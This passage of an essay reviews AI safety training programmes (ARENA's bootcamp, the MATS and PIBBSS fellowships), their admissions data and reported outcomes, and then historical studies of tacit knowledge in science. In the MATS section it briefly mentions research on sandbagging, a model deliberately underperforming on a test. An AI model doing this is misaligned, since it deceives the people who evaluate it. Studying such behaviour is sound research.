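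The student can also change "sat" to "ran" and check that the outputs for "the" and "cat" stay the same, as they should because both words come earlier. This test catches both mistakes, because even in the second one the size of the missing share depends on the last word.

It also helps to build the program in stages. The University of Washington's *CSED503 HW4* tells students to start with a minimal version of attention without a mask and to test each part as they add it. An error is then likely to be in the part they added last.

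A machine-learning program can run without crashing and still be wrong, so students learn through debugging to work out in advance what a correct program should do. Researchers need the same habit when a result looks surprisingly good.

Building attention also prepares participants for the interpretability exercises. One exercise covers *induction heads*, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a likely next word. Participants can recognise this pattern in a table of attention weights much more easily after calculating such a table themselves. Transformer Circuits, a series of interpretability research that ARENA's course draws on, has an even more demanding exercise in which the reader chooses the individual weights by hand. Its researchers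 found that this kept them from skipping over things they did not fully understand.

### Who got in

ARENA received 571 applications for the 2026 summer course, up from about 370 for the January course. Applicants filled in a form, took a coding test and had an interview. ARENA looks for people who program well in Python and are likely to work on AI safety. Their likely career matters because the same skills are useful for building more powerful AI. ARENA also advertises mainly where people already interested in AI safety will see it.

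ARENA's report on the course gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The higher figure is probably right, because the report also says that eight of the people selected could not come, which would leave the 27 who started. One of them left partway through. With 35 offers, about one applicant in 16 got a place, so the course was harder to get into than the gene-cloning course of 1980.

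Twelve of the 26 had a doctorate or were working towards one, and the group included people from epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Only four had been professional software engineers for more than a year. Many of the academics hoped to leave university research for AI safety.

However, eight of the 26 were already doing AI safety work or had come from a fellowship in it, so the course was further training for them. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme.

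### What the self-ratings show

Participants rated their own skills out of 10 before the course and again on the last day. They also estimated how long they would have needed to learn each week's material equally well on their own:

| Subject | Before | After | Time to learn alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 weeks |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 weeks |
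| Evaluations | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 weeks |

The estimates add up to 9.6 weeks for four weeks of teaching, so participants thought they had learned more than twice as fast as they would have alone. The advantage was small for evaluations, and some participants found those exercises less polished than the others.

One participant thought the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. ARENA's materials are free online, but many people who mean to study them at home will never finish. Such people would learn very little without the five weeks in London, so the figure of 9.6 weeks understates what the course did for them.

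The ratings are weak evidence of skill because nobody tested the participants at the end. Someone who rates their reinforcement learning at 6 may not be able to write a working program. ARENA also asked about specific tasks, which leave less room for interpretation. Average confidence in building a DQN agent, a common type of reinforcement-learning program, rose from 3.3 to 7.9. But ARENA could have measured this ability directly by asking participants to build one without help.

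People's standards also rise as they learn. A beginner might rate themselves 5 at the start, discover during the course how much there is to know, and rate themselves 6 at the end. If an expert would have given them 2 at the start, they have improved by four points but report only one. Participants in ARENA's autumn 2025 course told ARENA that the ratings understated their progress for this reason.

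Self-ratings can also overstate improvement if participants rate themselves too low at the start. When ARENA asked the 2026 summer group to look back at their first ratings, most thought them broadly accurate, but a sizeable minority said they had rated themselves too low. Only two thought they had rated themselves too high.

The timing of the second survey is another problem. People who have just spent five enjoyable weeks with their teachers may answer generously, and they have not yet had time to forget anything. A test six months later would be more informative.

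### Jobs at the end of the course

When the summer 2026 course ended, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety that would start within four months. All six had received their offers before the course began.

Six more were applying for a particular job in AI safety, and two of them said this had come about because they were at ARENA and LISA. LISA, the London Initiative for Safe AI, is the office where the course takes place, and many safety organisations and independent researchers share it. ARENA calls the two cases "counterfactual placements", which is premature, since neither person had been offered a job.

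Of the remaining 14, eight were applying for jobs in AI safety, five planned to, and one intended to work where AI safety overlaps with biosecurity. The group's average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them had risen from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10.

The office may have been as useful as the exercises for finding work. Participants rated the value of being there at 9.4 out of 10, and often said they had learned most about the field at lunch and dinner. When ARENA asked what they had gained most from the course, 18 mentioned machine-learning skills and 12 mentioned personal connections.

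### Comparison with earlier courses

The three previous courses had similar results:

| Course | Applications | Finished | Reinforcement learning, before and after | Time to learn alone | Confirmed full-time safety jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 3.2, 6.4 | 9.3 weeks | 8 |
| September–October 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 3.2, 5.8 | 10.8 weeks | 4 |
| January–February 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 4.0, 7.0 | 9.4 weeks | none reported |
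| May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 3.0, 6.0 | 9.6 weeks | 6 |

The last column cannot show which course was best at getting people jobs. According to ARENA, most of the eight people with offers in spring 2025 had them before they arrived and came because the material would help them in their new jobs. Four people in the January 2026 group were in hiring processes, and ARENA attributes one of those processes to the course.

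The January group enjoyed the course more than the summer group, rating it 9.7 on average compared with 8.8. Both groups reported the same three-point improvement in reinforcement learning, so how much participants enjoy a course seems to be a poor guide to how much they think they have learned.

Participants in autumn 2025 thought they would need 3.5 weeks to learn interpretability on their own, while those in summer 2026 thought they would need 2.4 weeks. Better AI tutors might explain the drop, but the estimate for neural networks rose from 1.6 to 2.6 weeks between the two 2026 courses, so the changes may just reflect who attended.

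The surveys stop on the last day of each course. In its advertisement for the ninth course, planned for October 5 to November 6, 2026, ARENA says that former participants have joined research fellowships such as MATS, worked as engineers at safety organisations and started safety organisations of their own, but it does not say how many. The four most recent courses had only 110 participants in total, so it would be fairly easy to find out what each was working on a year or two later.

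### Other bootcamps

Other organisers can teach ARENA's material outside London. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford*, a two-week course from June 30 to July 11, 2025, included some of it. Students built the smallest version of GPT-2, learned interpretability methods and replicated research papers. The course was for people new to interpretability who already knew some Python and linear algebra.

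ARENA calls such programmes "satellites". After its autumn 2025 course, it decided that helping satellites and people studying alone would do more good than small improvements to the London course. It has since moved its exercises to a new website and plans to add features such as progress trackers. These features may help people keep going, but a website cannot replace working beside a partner or meeting someone who is hiring over lunch.

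ML4Good (2026) advertised free residential bootcamps in Britain and France that lasted only eight days and took about 20 people each. Some were technical and others covered policy and strategy. ML4Good too wanted applicants who had already taken a first step into AI safety, such as an introductory course.

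## MATS and PIBBSS, mentored research fellowships in AI safety

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) and PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) pay people to spend about three months on a research project under an experienced AI safety researcher. Fellows usually work on a question nobody has answered, whereas participants at ARENA, the five-week coding course, mostly do exercises with known answers.

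MATS is much larger than PIBBSS and chooses fellows mainly to suit the research its mentors want done. PIBBSS recruits scientists from other fields and asks what they could contribute to AI safety with the methods they already know.

### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS planned for about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. The programme ran for 12 weeks from June to August, in Berkeley, London or remotely, depending on the mentor. The Woods Hole courses charge fees, but MATS offered each fellow housing, meals, travel, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing. For 120 fellows, the stipends and computing alone would cost about $3.2 million.

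MATS is moving to three cohorts a year. Its first autumn cohort is running for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, 2026. The autumn stipend is $5,000 a month, and the computing allowance is $8,000 a month, nearly twice the summer rate. Fellows need computing as phage workers needed dishes and agar, but computing costs far more. This cohort has two new tracks, one on biosecurity and one for people who want to start AI safety organisations.

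Each fellow has a mentor and a research manager, who helps define the project, keep it moving and deal with obstacles, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Fellows can also go to seminars and workshops. Dan Valentine, a former fellow who now works at Anthropic, recalled that his mentor spent a lot of time discussing the research and advising on its direction. The mentor also got the team access to more models and money for computing, and introduced them to people who became collaborators.

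MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or little more than one fellow per mentor. Mark Adams could teach 14 students in his 1948 phage class because they all did the same experiments and one instructor could spot the same mistake at several benches. A MATS mentor has to think about a different problem for each project.

Most fellows stay longer than the first three months. In 2025, MATS reported that 75 of 98 researchers were continuing in a six-month extension. The funded extension now lasts 6 to 12 months, so a fellow who takes it spends about 9 to 15 months in the programme, which is closer to a short research job than to a summer course.

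### Fellows from physics and biology

Naci Cankaya has a master's degree in physics from RWTH Aachen University in Germany. He researched AI hardware and its supply chains with Mauricio Baker as his mentor at MATS and Aaron Scher as his mentor at SPAR, another mentored research programme. He now works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on ways to check how people are developing and using AI. Countries that agreed to limit AI development would need such checks to confirm that the others were complying.

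Cankaya is a good example of a field switch because his main work has moved from physics to AI. He credits MATS with boosting his career, research experience, professional network and confidence "immeasurably". But he also had a mentor at SPAR, and a physicist who seeks out two such programmes has probably already decided to leave physics.

Joseph Bloom studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne. At MATS his mentor was Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher. Bloom now heads the Model Transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute. His team has published research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

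MATS publishes these stories to attract applicants, so it chose people who did well. Some of the others on the page did not change fields. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, already had a background in machine learning and had done independent alignment research. He believes that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he runs, would almost certainly not exist without MATS, because founders have to know and trust each other. At MATS they could watch each other work for weeks before committing.

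### How MATS chose 120 people from 2,200

The most detailed account of MATS's selection process is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated May 10. The website lists no author or publisher, but the analyses are very probably internal work by or for MATS, because they use its application records and mentors' ratings and recommend changes for the autumn cohort. Several of the summaries do not match the tables.

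About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. They described their backgrounds and chose research tracks, and a large language model screened out those who clearly fell short. A language model then scored the rest against set criteria, and about 600 people went on to the last stage, where they applied to particular mentors or teams, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants.

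For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, and software engineering and mathematics made up the rest. MATS left the research mark unchanged if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant.

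This matters a lot to someone changing fields. Suppose a neuroscientist gets 8 out of 10 for research skills, 5 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills. If the research experience counts as directly relevant, the total is 4.0 + 1.75 + 1.05, or 6.8. If it counts as distant, the total is 5.2. To make up the difference on technical execution alone, the neuroscientist would need a mark of nearly 10 instead of 5.

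MATS says it welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, and a strong one could still get through. The penalty would make sense if people with distant experience did worse in the programme, but nobody could check this in May 2026 because mentors had not yet rated the fellows MATS chose with this formula.

References also favoured people who already had contacts in the field. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted admission better than any other kind of reference. It only modestly predicted how mentors later rated a fellow, and most of that association disappeared once the analysis controlled for other parts of the application.

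It is harder to tell whether the applicants are changing. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share with doctorates fell from 28% to 8% between the ninth and tenth cohorts. But the tenth cohort's percentages add to only 75%, so a quarter of its applicants are missing from the breakdown. The drop may come from a change in the application form.

### The coding test

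Applicants to earlier cohorts took a standard coding test from a company called CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares the scores with admission and with the ratings that mentors later gave:

| Cohort | Chance that a successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
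| Eighth | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 78% | 0.02 | 71 |

The first figure would be 50% if the test had nothing to do with admission. The correlation compares the fellows' ranking on the test with their ranking in the mentors' ratings, and would be 1 if the two rankings were the same and about 0 if they were unrelated. So people with good scores were more likely to get in, but their mentors rated them no higher than the other fellows.

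The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. This does not quite follow, because the correlation leaves out everyone MATS rejected, and the test might keep out people who could not have managed the work. Similarly, height may be a poor guide to which professional basketball players score the most points, since nearly all of them are tall, but it still matters when a team recruits.

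Selection could also hide a real benefit from coding skill, because an applicant who got in with a poor coding score probably had some other strength, such as a good knowledge of AI safety. The detailed ratings fit this explanation fairly well. In the eighth cohort, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to its aims, with a correlation of −0.33 in both cases.

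MATS could find out by admitting some promising people without looking at their coding scores. It would need more than a handful, since even in a group of 70 the correlation can easily be off by 0.2.

### How well applications predict mentors' ratings

The rest of the application did not predict mentors' ratings much better. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, background and, for the eighth and ninth cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. Together these explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth.

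The accompanying text gives the figure as less than 25%. That is wrong for two of the three cohorts, but it may still be closer to the truth, because some features will match the ratings by luck when a calculation uses many features and few people. With eight features and 67 people, random numbers would explain about 12% of the variation on average.

The analysis suggests that much of the remaining variation depends on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor get on. The ratings are also rough. Mentors marked fellows separately on subject knowledge, research, understanding of AI safety and commitment to it, but the four marks mostly rose and fell together, probably because mentors who liked a fellow's work gave that fellow higher marks for everything.

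Mentors rated fellows about 7 out of 10 on average in every cohort from the sixth to the ninth. MATS began to review some applications centrally in the ninth, so the steady average could mean that the new process made no difference. But mentors may judge each fellow against others they have recently seen, in which case the average would stay the same even if the fellows improved.

### Where MATS fellows went next

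In its 2025 call for applications, MATS said 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026, it reported about 80% for all alumni. By late summer 2026, after 631 people had taken part, MATS reported 75% on its website. The figure may have dropped because many people had finished recently and were still looking for work.

The figure for people who finished before 2025 is the most useful of the three, because everyone it covers had at least a few months to find a job. But MATS does not explain how it traced its alumni or which jobs it counted.

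*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis from outside MATS, reviewed more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS. It found that around 80% were still working in AI safety, a result described as preliminary. More than 10% had gone on to another fellowship, which suggests that a few months was not always enough for a newcomer to get a permanent job.

MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, which is roughly a quarter of everyone who had taken part by then. People chose whether to answer, and those with good news were probably more likely to do so. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports what they thought had made the difference:

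| Benefit of MATS | Mentions |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill came first in this table, although according to the text below it, connections and résumés "dominate the list" and alumni mentioned skill less often. That description makes more sense if résumés, connections and references count as one benefit, with 75 mentions in total, since all three help someone get a job without making them better at it. The survey therefore supports both views of the programme, depending on how one groups the answers.

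The survey's employment figures are too unreliable to use. They show all 18 respondents from one of the latest cohorts working at companies building the most advanced AI, and 94% of the same people working at AI safety organisations. Some companies could count as both, but it is very unlikely that all 18 had found jobs at companies building the most advanced AI.

### PIBBSS asks newcomers for their methods

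PIBBSS started its fellowship in 2022. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, but the fellowship has kept the PIBBSS name. In summer 2026 it ran from June to September in London, with a stipend of $4,000 a month and help with housing.

PIBBSS will bring about 20 researchers to Cape Town for its first winter fellowship, from November 2026 to February 2027. It offers them $3,000 a month, accommodation, meals on working days and a return flight. It mainly wants people who have a doctorate or are close to one, in subjects such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy and linguistics. Applicants do not need to have a project already, because the organisers help them develop one during the interviews and match them with a mentor.

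A neuroscientist at PIBBSS already has research methods and needs to find a problem in AI safety where they would be useful, so the mentor's main job is to know the field's problems. Bench courses are designed for newcomers who lack the methods. Benzer, for example, understood why phages were interesting but could not count them until the phage course taught him how.

*Retrospective*, by Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić, who ran the fellowship in 2023, describes several of that year's projects. In one, Matthew Lutz drew on his earlier research into how army ants behave in groups. An ant colony can do things that no single ant can, and he ran experiments to see whether groups of language models might also develop abilities that one more powerful model would not have.

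Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, proposed holding AI companies liable for harm even if they had not been careless, with extra damages to account for risks too large to insure. He could change subjects without leaving a law school because he was still doing legal research.

Nischal Mainali took a method from neuroscience. Researchers who record from many brain cells at once can treat the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension for each cell. If three cells fire 5, 2 and 9 times a second, the point is (5, 2, 9). As the activity changes, the points trace out a shape, which may reveal how the cells represent information. The same calculation works on the artificial neurons in a language model.

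One fellow reported, however, that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be of no use for understanding AI models. One likely reason is that neuroscientists have had to work without seeing most of the brain. Researchers studying an artificial network can read every number in it and rerun it under identical conditions, so they may have little use for methods designed to draw conclusions from a few recorded cells.

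Mistakes can also be harder to catch than on a bench course. Adams could look at a student's dish and see that the dilution was wrong. If a biologist compares ants with language models, the mentor may know too little about ants, and the biologist too little about language models, to notice an error.

### From biomedical research to interpretability

Matthew Clarke came to the 2024 fellowship from biomedical research. His project used *sparse autoencoders*, a tool for studying what happens inside a language model. The model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers that mean little on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few "features", chosen from thousands. Some features are easy to interpret, and one might be active whenever the text is about dogs.

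Clarke studied how often features are active together. Suppose two features are each active on 1% of a million words. If they have nothing to do with each other, they should both be active on about

0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 words

If two features are both active on 3,000 words, they are probably connected. Clarke found that features do not behave independently, and that some pairs are active together far more often than most. This is a problem for researchers who interpret features one at a time, because a group of features may mean something that none of them means alone.

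Biologists make similar calculations to find genes that work together, but PIBBSS credits Clarke's background with "methodological rigor" and doesn't mention a particular technique from biology, so he may have brought good research habits more than a method. He also had to learn a lot about interpretability to do the project, so the fellowship probably also taught him some of the kind of thing a bench course would.

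### What PIBBSS reports about its fellows

The first cohort had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk before the fellowship began.

Afterwards PIBBSS estimated that 6 to 10 of the fellows had made interesting research progress and that 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. It also thought the fellowship had made a real difference to 12 people, many of whom had known little or nothing about the subject before. Some had changed their research or taken new jobs, but PIBBSS did not say how many. The organisers said it was largely too early to know who would stay in the field.

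They also acknowledged that during the three months fellows produced too little that other researchers could read and criticise. One reason was that many still had academic careers to think about and preferred to work towards a formal paper, which takes longer than an online post. A physicist on a three-week course can put such concerns aside more easily than someone who has given up a whole summer of research.

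The other main failure was in teaching. Some fellows wanted to apply ideas from their own subjects to current AI systems but did not know enough about machine learning, and the organisers did not have time to teach them enough. PIBBSS decided to give more weight to machine learning experience when choosing people for such projects. A programme that recruits people for their knowledge of other fields may therefore still have to teach them some of the new field's methods, or choose people who already know them.

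PIBBSS did not publish a detailed evaluation of the first projects. It later said they were difficult to judge from partial results when each mentor had different reasons for thinking a project worthwhile. This is fair for basic research, but it leaves outsiders relying on the organisers' own estimates.

The 18 fellows in 2023 averaged about three more years of research experience than the first group. They worked remotely for the first half and together in Prague for the second. They had to submit reports at the start, middle and end, setting out their plans and what might go wrong. Ammann and Nešić thought this led to more and better written work. They were also surprised by how many fellows remained committed to working on AI risk, but again gave no number.

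In 2024, PIBBSS moved the fellowship to LISA, the London office that also hosts ARENA. Twelve fellows presented or reported on projects that year. Six of the eight mentors who rated the results gave them at least 7 out of 10, and one described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability. Fellows wanted a closer group, more help with experiments and more support after the programme ended.

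Some of the career changes PIBBSS lists are hard to classify. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the mathematics of how neural networks learn. He planned to keep collaborating with AI safety researchers and perhaps to supervise students in the area. This could become a field switch or remain a second interest for a mathematician with a secure job.

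### Two kinds of researcher

Ryan Kidd of MATS gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 and compared the two programmes in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He thought most MATS fellows were "Iterators", who improve on existing research through experiments. He considered PIBBSS better suited to "Connectors", who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Connectors are rare and take years to develop, and few AI safety employers are looking for them.

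Kidd thought the ideal training for a Connector would last 12 to 24 months. At the time, MATS lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. With today's longest extension, a fellow can stay at MATS for 14 or 15 months, which is within Kidd's range. PIBBSS still lasts about three months.

Ammann, who had co-founded PIBBSS and stepped down from running it that June, replied that she had not been entirely happy with its research in the first two years. She had seen many attractive theories come to nothing because nobody tested them against a real system. PIBBSS had therefore begun to admit a few people who do experiments on AI models. She thought they should make up about 10–15% of a cohort, and worried that the programme would lose something essential if they made up more than 20%.

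Ammann's best example of what PIBBSS could do was its support for Adam Shai, who applied *computational mechanics* to AI models. This is a theory from physics about what a system must remember of its past to predict its future. She acknowledged that Shai's ideas were already fairly mature. MATS also lists computational mechanics among the research its fellows have helped develop, so both programmes may be counting the same success.

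Kidd worried that PIBBSS was becoming another programme for mainstream interpretability research. A PIBBSS mentor who worked in that area disagreed, arguing that PIBBSS could still bring in people whom MATS would reject. A programme that takes only the top tenth of applicants by measured ability is unlikely to select those with the most unusual backgrounds. MATS's 2026 scoring formula makes such applicants even less likely to get into its empirical track, because a scientist whose research is far from AI safety loses 40% of the research mark before any mentor sees the application.

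## Why some methods are learned in person and not from papers

Mark Adams's account of phage methods was in print from 1950, and ARENA puts its exercises online for free. Yet people kept travelling to Cold Spring Harbor to learn phage methods, and still travel to London for ARENA. They may go for tacit knowledge that they could not get from reading. Or they may already have the information, and go because a timetable, a partner and an expert's reassurance help them use it.

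### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge and summed it up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was cycling. Cyclists stay upright by steering towards the side on which they are falling, but hardly any of them could state the rule. A cyclist leaning at an angle *θ* and travelling at speed *v* balances on a curve of radius

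*v*² ÷ (*g* × tan *θ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half the speed it is about 7 metres. A beginner who memorised this formula would still fall off.

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career looking for tacit knowledge in physics laboratories. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, listed five kinds. In a 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he reduced them to three:

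| Kind | Why it stays tacit | Example | What a short course can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | People could write it down but have kept it secret, lacked space or not realised that others needed it | How much broth a fussy phage needs in its agar | Pass on a good deal of it |
| Somatic | It depends on a trained body | Judging when the needle touches the agar in tetrad dissection | Get the student started |
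| Collective | People learn it only by living or working in a group | Knowing which results a field will find convincing | Offer a first exposure |

Collins's categories can overlap in a single activity. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding safely in traffic also takes collective knowledge, because drivers in different cities expect different things from cyclists.

The last column of the table is inferred from how long each kind takes to learn. A teacher can correct a wrong chemical in a minute, and a student can begin to develop a manual skill in three weeks if they keep practising at home. Learning what researchers in a field care about takes much longer. The annual phage meetings and Fred Sherman's telephone calls with former students probably did more to teach this than the courses did.

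### Copying the TEA laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had made a gas laser work above about half that pressure, because the electric discharge that powers the laser tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form, and sent them across the laser's axis instead of along it. They called it a Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure (TEA) laser.

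The TEA laser was a small machine that cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reports on seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to in the summer of 1971. Five were university departments and two belonged to the government. He also interviewed scientists at the North American laboratories that had helped them.

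The British scientists could read journal articles, and some also had unpublished reports. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but Collins found nobody who had succeeded. Every laboratory that got one working had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Twice, people told him about failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

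Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins explains one cause of failure. The laser draws its pulse from a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge. People working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up to the top electrode. But a longer lead has more inductance, which slows the rise of the current. If *L* is the inductance and *C* the capacitance, the current in a simple circuit peaks after a time of about

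(π ÷ 2) × √(*LC*)

Even a correct circuit diagram shows only how the parts are connected, not how far apart they should be. Scientists who had visited another laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. This distance matters because a longer lead has more inductance, which makes the current rise more slowly. With a capacitance of 0.02 microfarads and an inductance of 0.2 microhenries, the current peaks in a tenth of a microsecond. If the lead has four times the inductance, the current takes twice as long to peak, and an arc has more time to form.

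The frame can be described in one sentence, so this know-how was relational. The experts had not written it down partly because they did not fully understand their own machines. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow this advice could not make the electrodes. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

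Competition was another reason. Some scientists answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one told Collins that he always told the truth "but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that articles contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Visits were therefore valuable partly because they made concealment harder.

Collins accepted that the TEA laser suited his argument unusually well, because it was too new for scientists to have learned the know-how as students. He did not claim that copying it from print was impossible. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version, so some groups could work out much of it for themselves.

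### Measuring how long sapphire rings

Collins's sapphire study adds something that the laser study lacks, a visitor who changed people's minds before anyone got the right result. The *quality factor*, or Q, of a material describes how slowly its vibrations die away. If a crystal vibrates *f* times a second, then after *t* seconds the vibration has shrunk to a fraction

e^(−π*ft* ÷ Q)

of its original size. Physicists wanted mirrors with a high Q for gravitational-wave detectors, because they add less noise. A group at Moscow State University had reported a Q of 400 million for sapphire about 20 years earlier, but until the summer of 1999 nobody in the West had measured more than about 50 million. Some Western scientists doubted the Russian figure.

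The crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. At that frequency, the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve if the Q is 400 million, and under five minutes if it is 50 million. Collins says the halving can take tens of years, which cannot be right for these crystals.

To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and watches the vibration fade. Some energy always escapes into the thread, and the losses add up:

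1 ÷ Q(measured) = 1 ÷ Q(crystal) + 1 ÷ Q(support)

If the crystal has a Q of 400 million but the support alone would limit the Q to 50 million, the measured Q is about 44 million. A very good crystal on a poor support is therefore hard to tell from a mediocre crystal.

A team from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian scientist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Glasgow leader told Collins, "You either trust them or you don't," and the team still came home convinced that the Russian results were genuine, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked.

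The Glasgow team also changed how they did the experiment. They had been tempted to accept a reading if it stayed the same all morning, but Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days. He saved time by using a weaker vacuum for trial runs. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. The Russians had already published advice to grease the thread with something like pork fat, but nobody could say exactly how much to use. Checkhov sometimes ran the thread along his nose or behind his ear. When the Glasgow team tried this, they found only some people had suitable skin.

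Most of these tricks are relational, since Collins was able to write them down. Judging the grease by eye is closer to a somatic skill. The team said they had learned "patience" most of all. That patience could be knowledge about the experiment or simply a reason to keep going.

Checkhov left a piece of sapphire in Glasgow. The team tried 20 ways of hanging it over three weeks and never measured more than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said, but they still trusted him. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after a week's work they measured more than 100 million. They got a similar result with an American crystal, so the Russians' success did not depend on special sapphire. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

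The visits clearly settled the Glasgow team's doubts, but it is harder to tell how much skill the team gained from each one. In 1999 the team had a better crystal as well as another week with Checkhov, so their earlier failure may have had little to do with technique. An Australian group also reported repeating the Russian result independently that July.

### Feynman diagrams

Some methods in theoretical physics also spread mainly through people. In the late 1940s Richard Feynman began to use simple line drawings to organise calculations about electrons and light. Each line and each junction in a diagram stands for a factor in a formula. In the simplest diagram for two electrons repelling each other, the electrons exchange one particle of light, which takes two junctions. Every extra pair of junctions makes a diagram's contribution smaller by a factor of roughly 137, so a physicist can start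 with the simplest diagrams and add more for greater accuracy. Beginners find it hard to identify all the diagrams that matter without counting any twice.

*Drawing Theories Apart*, a Physics Today review of the historian David Kaiser's book of the same name, says that few of Feynman's first listeners understood him and that he was slow to publish. Kaiser describes how Feynman diagrams spread from teacher to student and between physics departments, with Freeman Dyson, who had learned the method from Feynman, as the central figure.

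Young researchers with temporary posts carried the diagrams to new places. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, only about one in six physicists with a new doctorate took such a post just after the Second World War, but numbers then grew exponentially. The posts were meant to add hands-on learning to the "book learning" of a doctorate. Researchers travelled to learn a skill, then took it to their next job.

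Tacit knowledge could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that physicists whose colleagues used the diagrams heard about them sooner and could ask why they were worth learning. A better test would look at departments that received Dyson's papers but had no visitors. If physicists there learned the method from print almost as quickly as those who had visitors, then personal contact mainly helped by making physicists aware of the method.

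### One protocol, many versions

Kaiser's title refers to how physicists in different places adapted the diagrams to different purposes. Jordan and Lynch (1992), in *The sociology of a genetic engineering technique*, describe similar variation in the plasmid prep, a procedure for extracting plasmids from bacteria. The procedure was so routine that senior scientists gave it to juniors as a chore. Printed instructions were easy to find, and suppliers had begun to sell kits.

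Laboratories still did the plasmid prep differently. According to *The Plasmid Prep by Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch*, an online newsletter about the study, one laboratory head ordered everyone to follow a supplier's protocol exactly. The results were acceptable, but it later turned out that one technician had been leaving out two steps without realising it. His results were "superb", and he had cut the three-hour procedure by an hour. The rest of the laboratory adopted his version and went on teaching it after he left.

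A new researcher called Edward asked his nine colleagues to show him how they did the prep, and each showed him a different method. None could give a good reason for the differences. The written procedure didn't work for him either at first. After many mistakes it began to work, though he said he wasn't doing anything differently.

Edward may have improved his handling of the samples without noticing, which would be an example of somatic knowledge. But his colleagues' explanations should make us more cautious about learning in person. One laboratory turned off the overhead lights whenever anyone worked with DNA, and others insisted on particular flasks. A student who learns from an expert picks up both useful habits and superstitions, and often the expert cannot tell which are which.

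### How much can manuals, kits and company replace?

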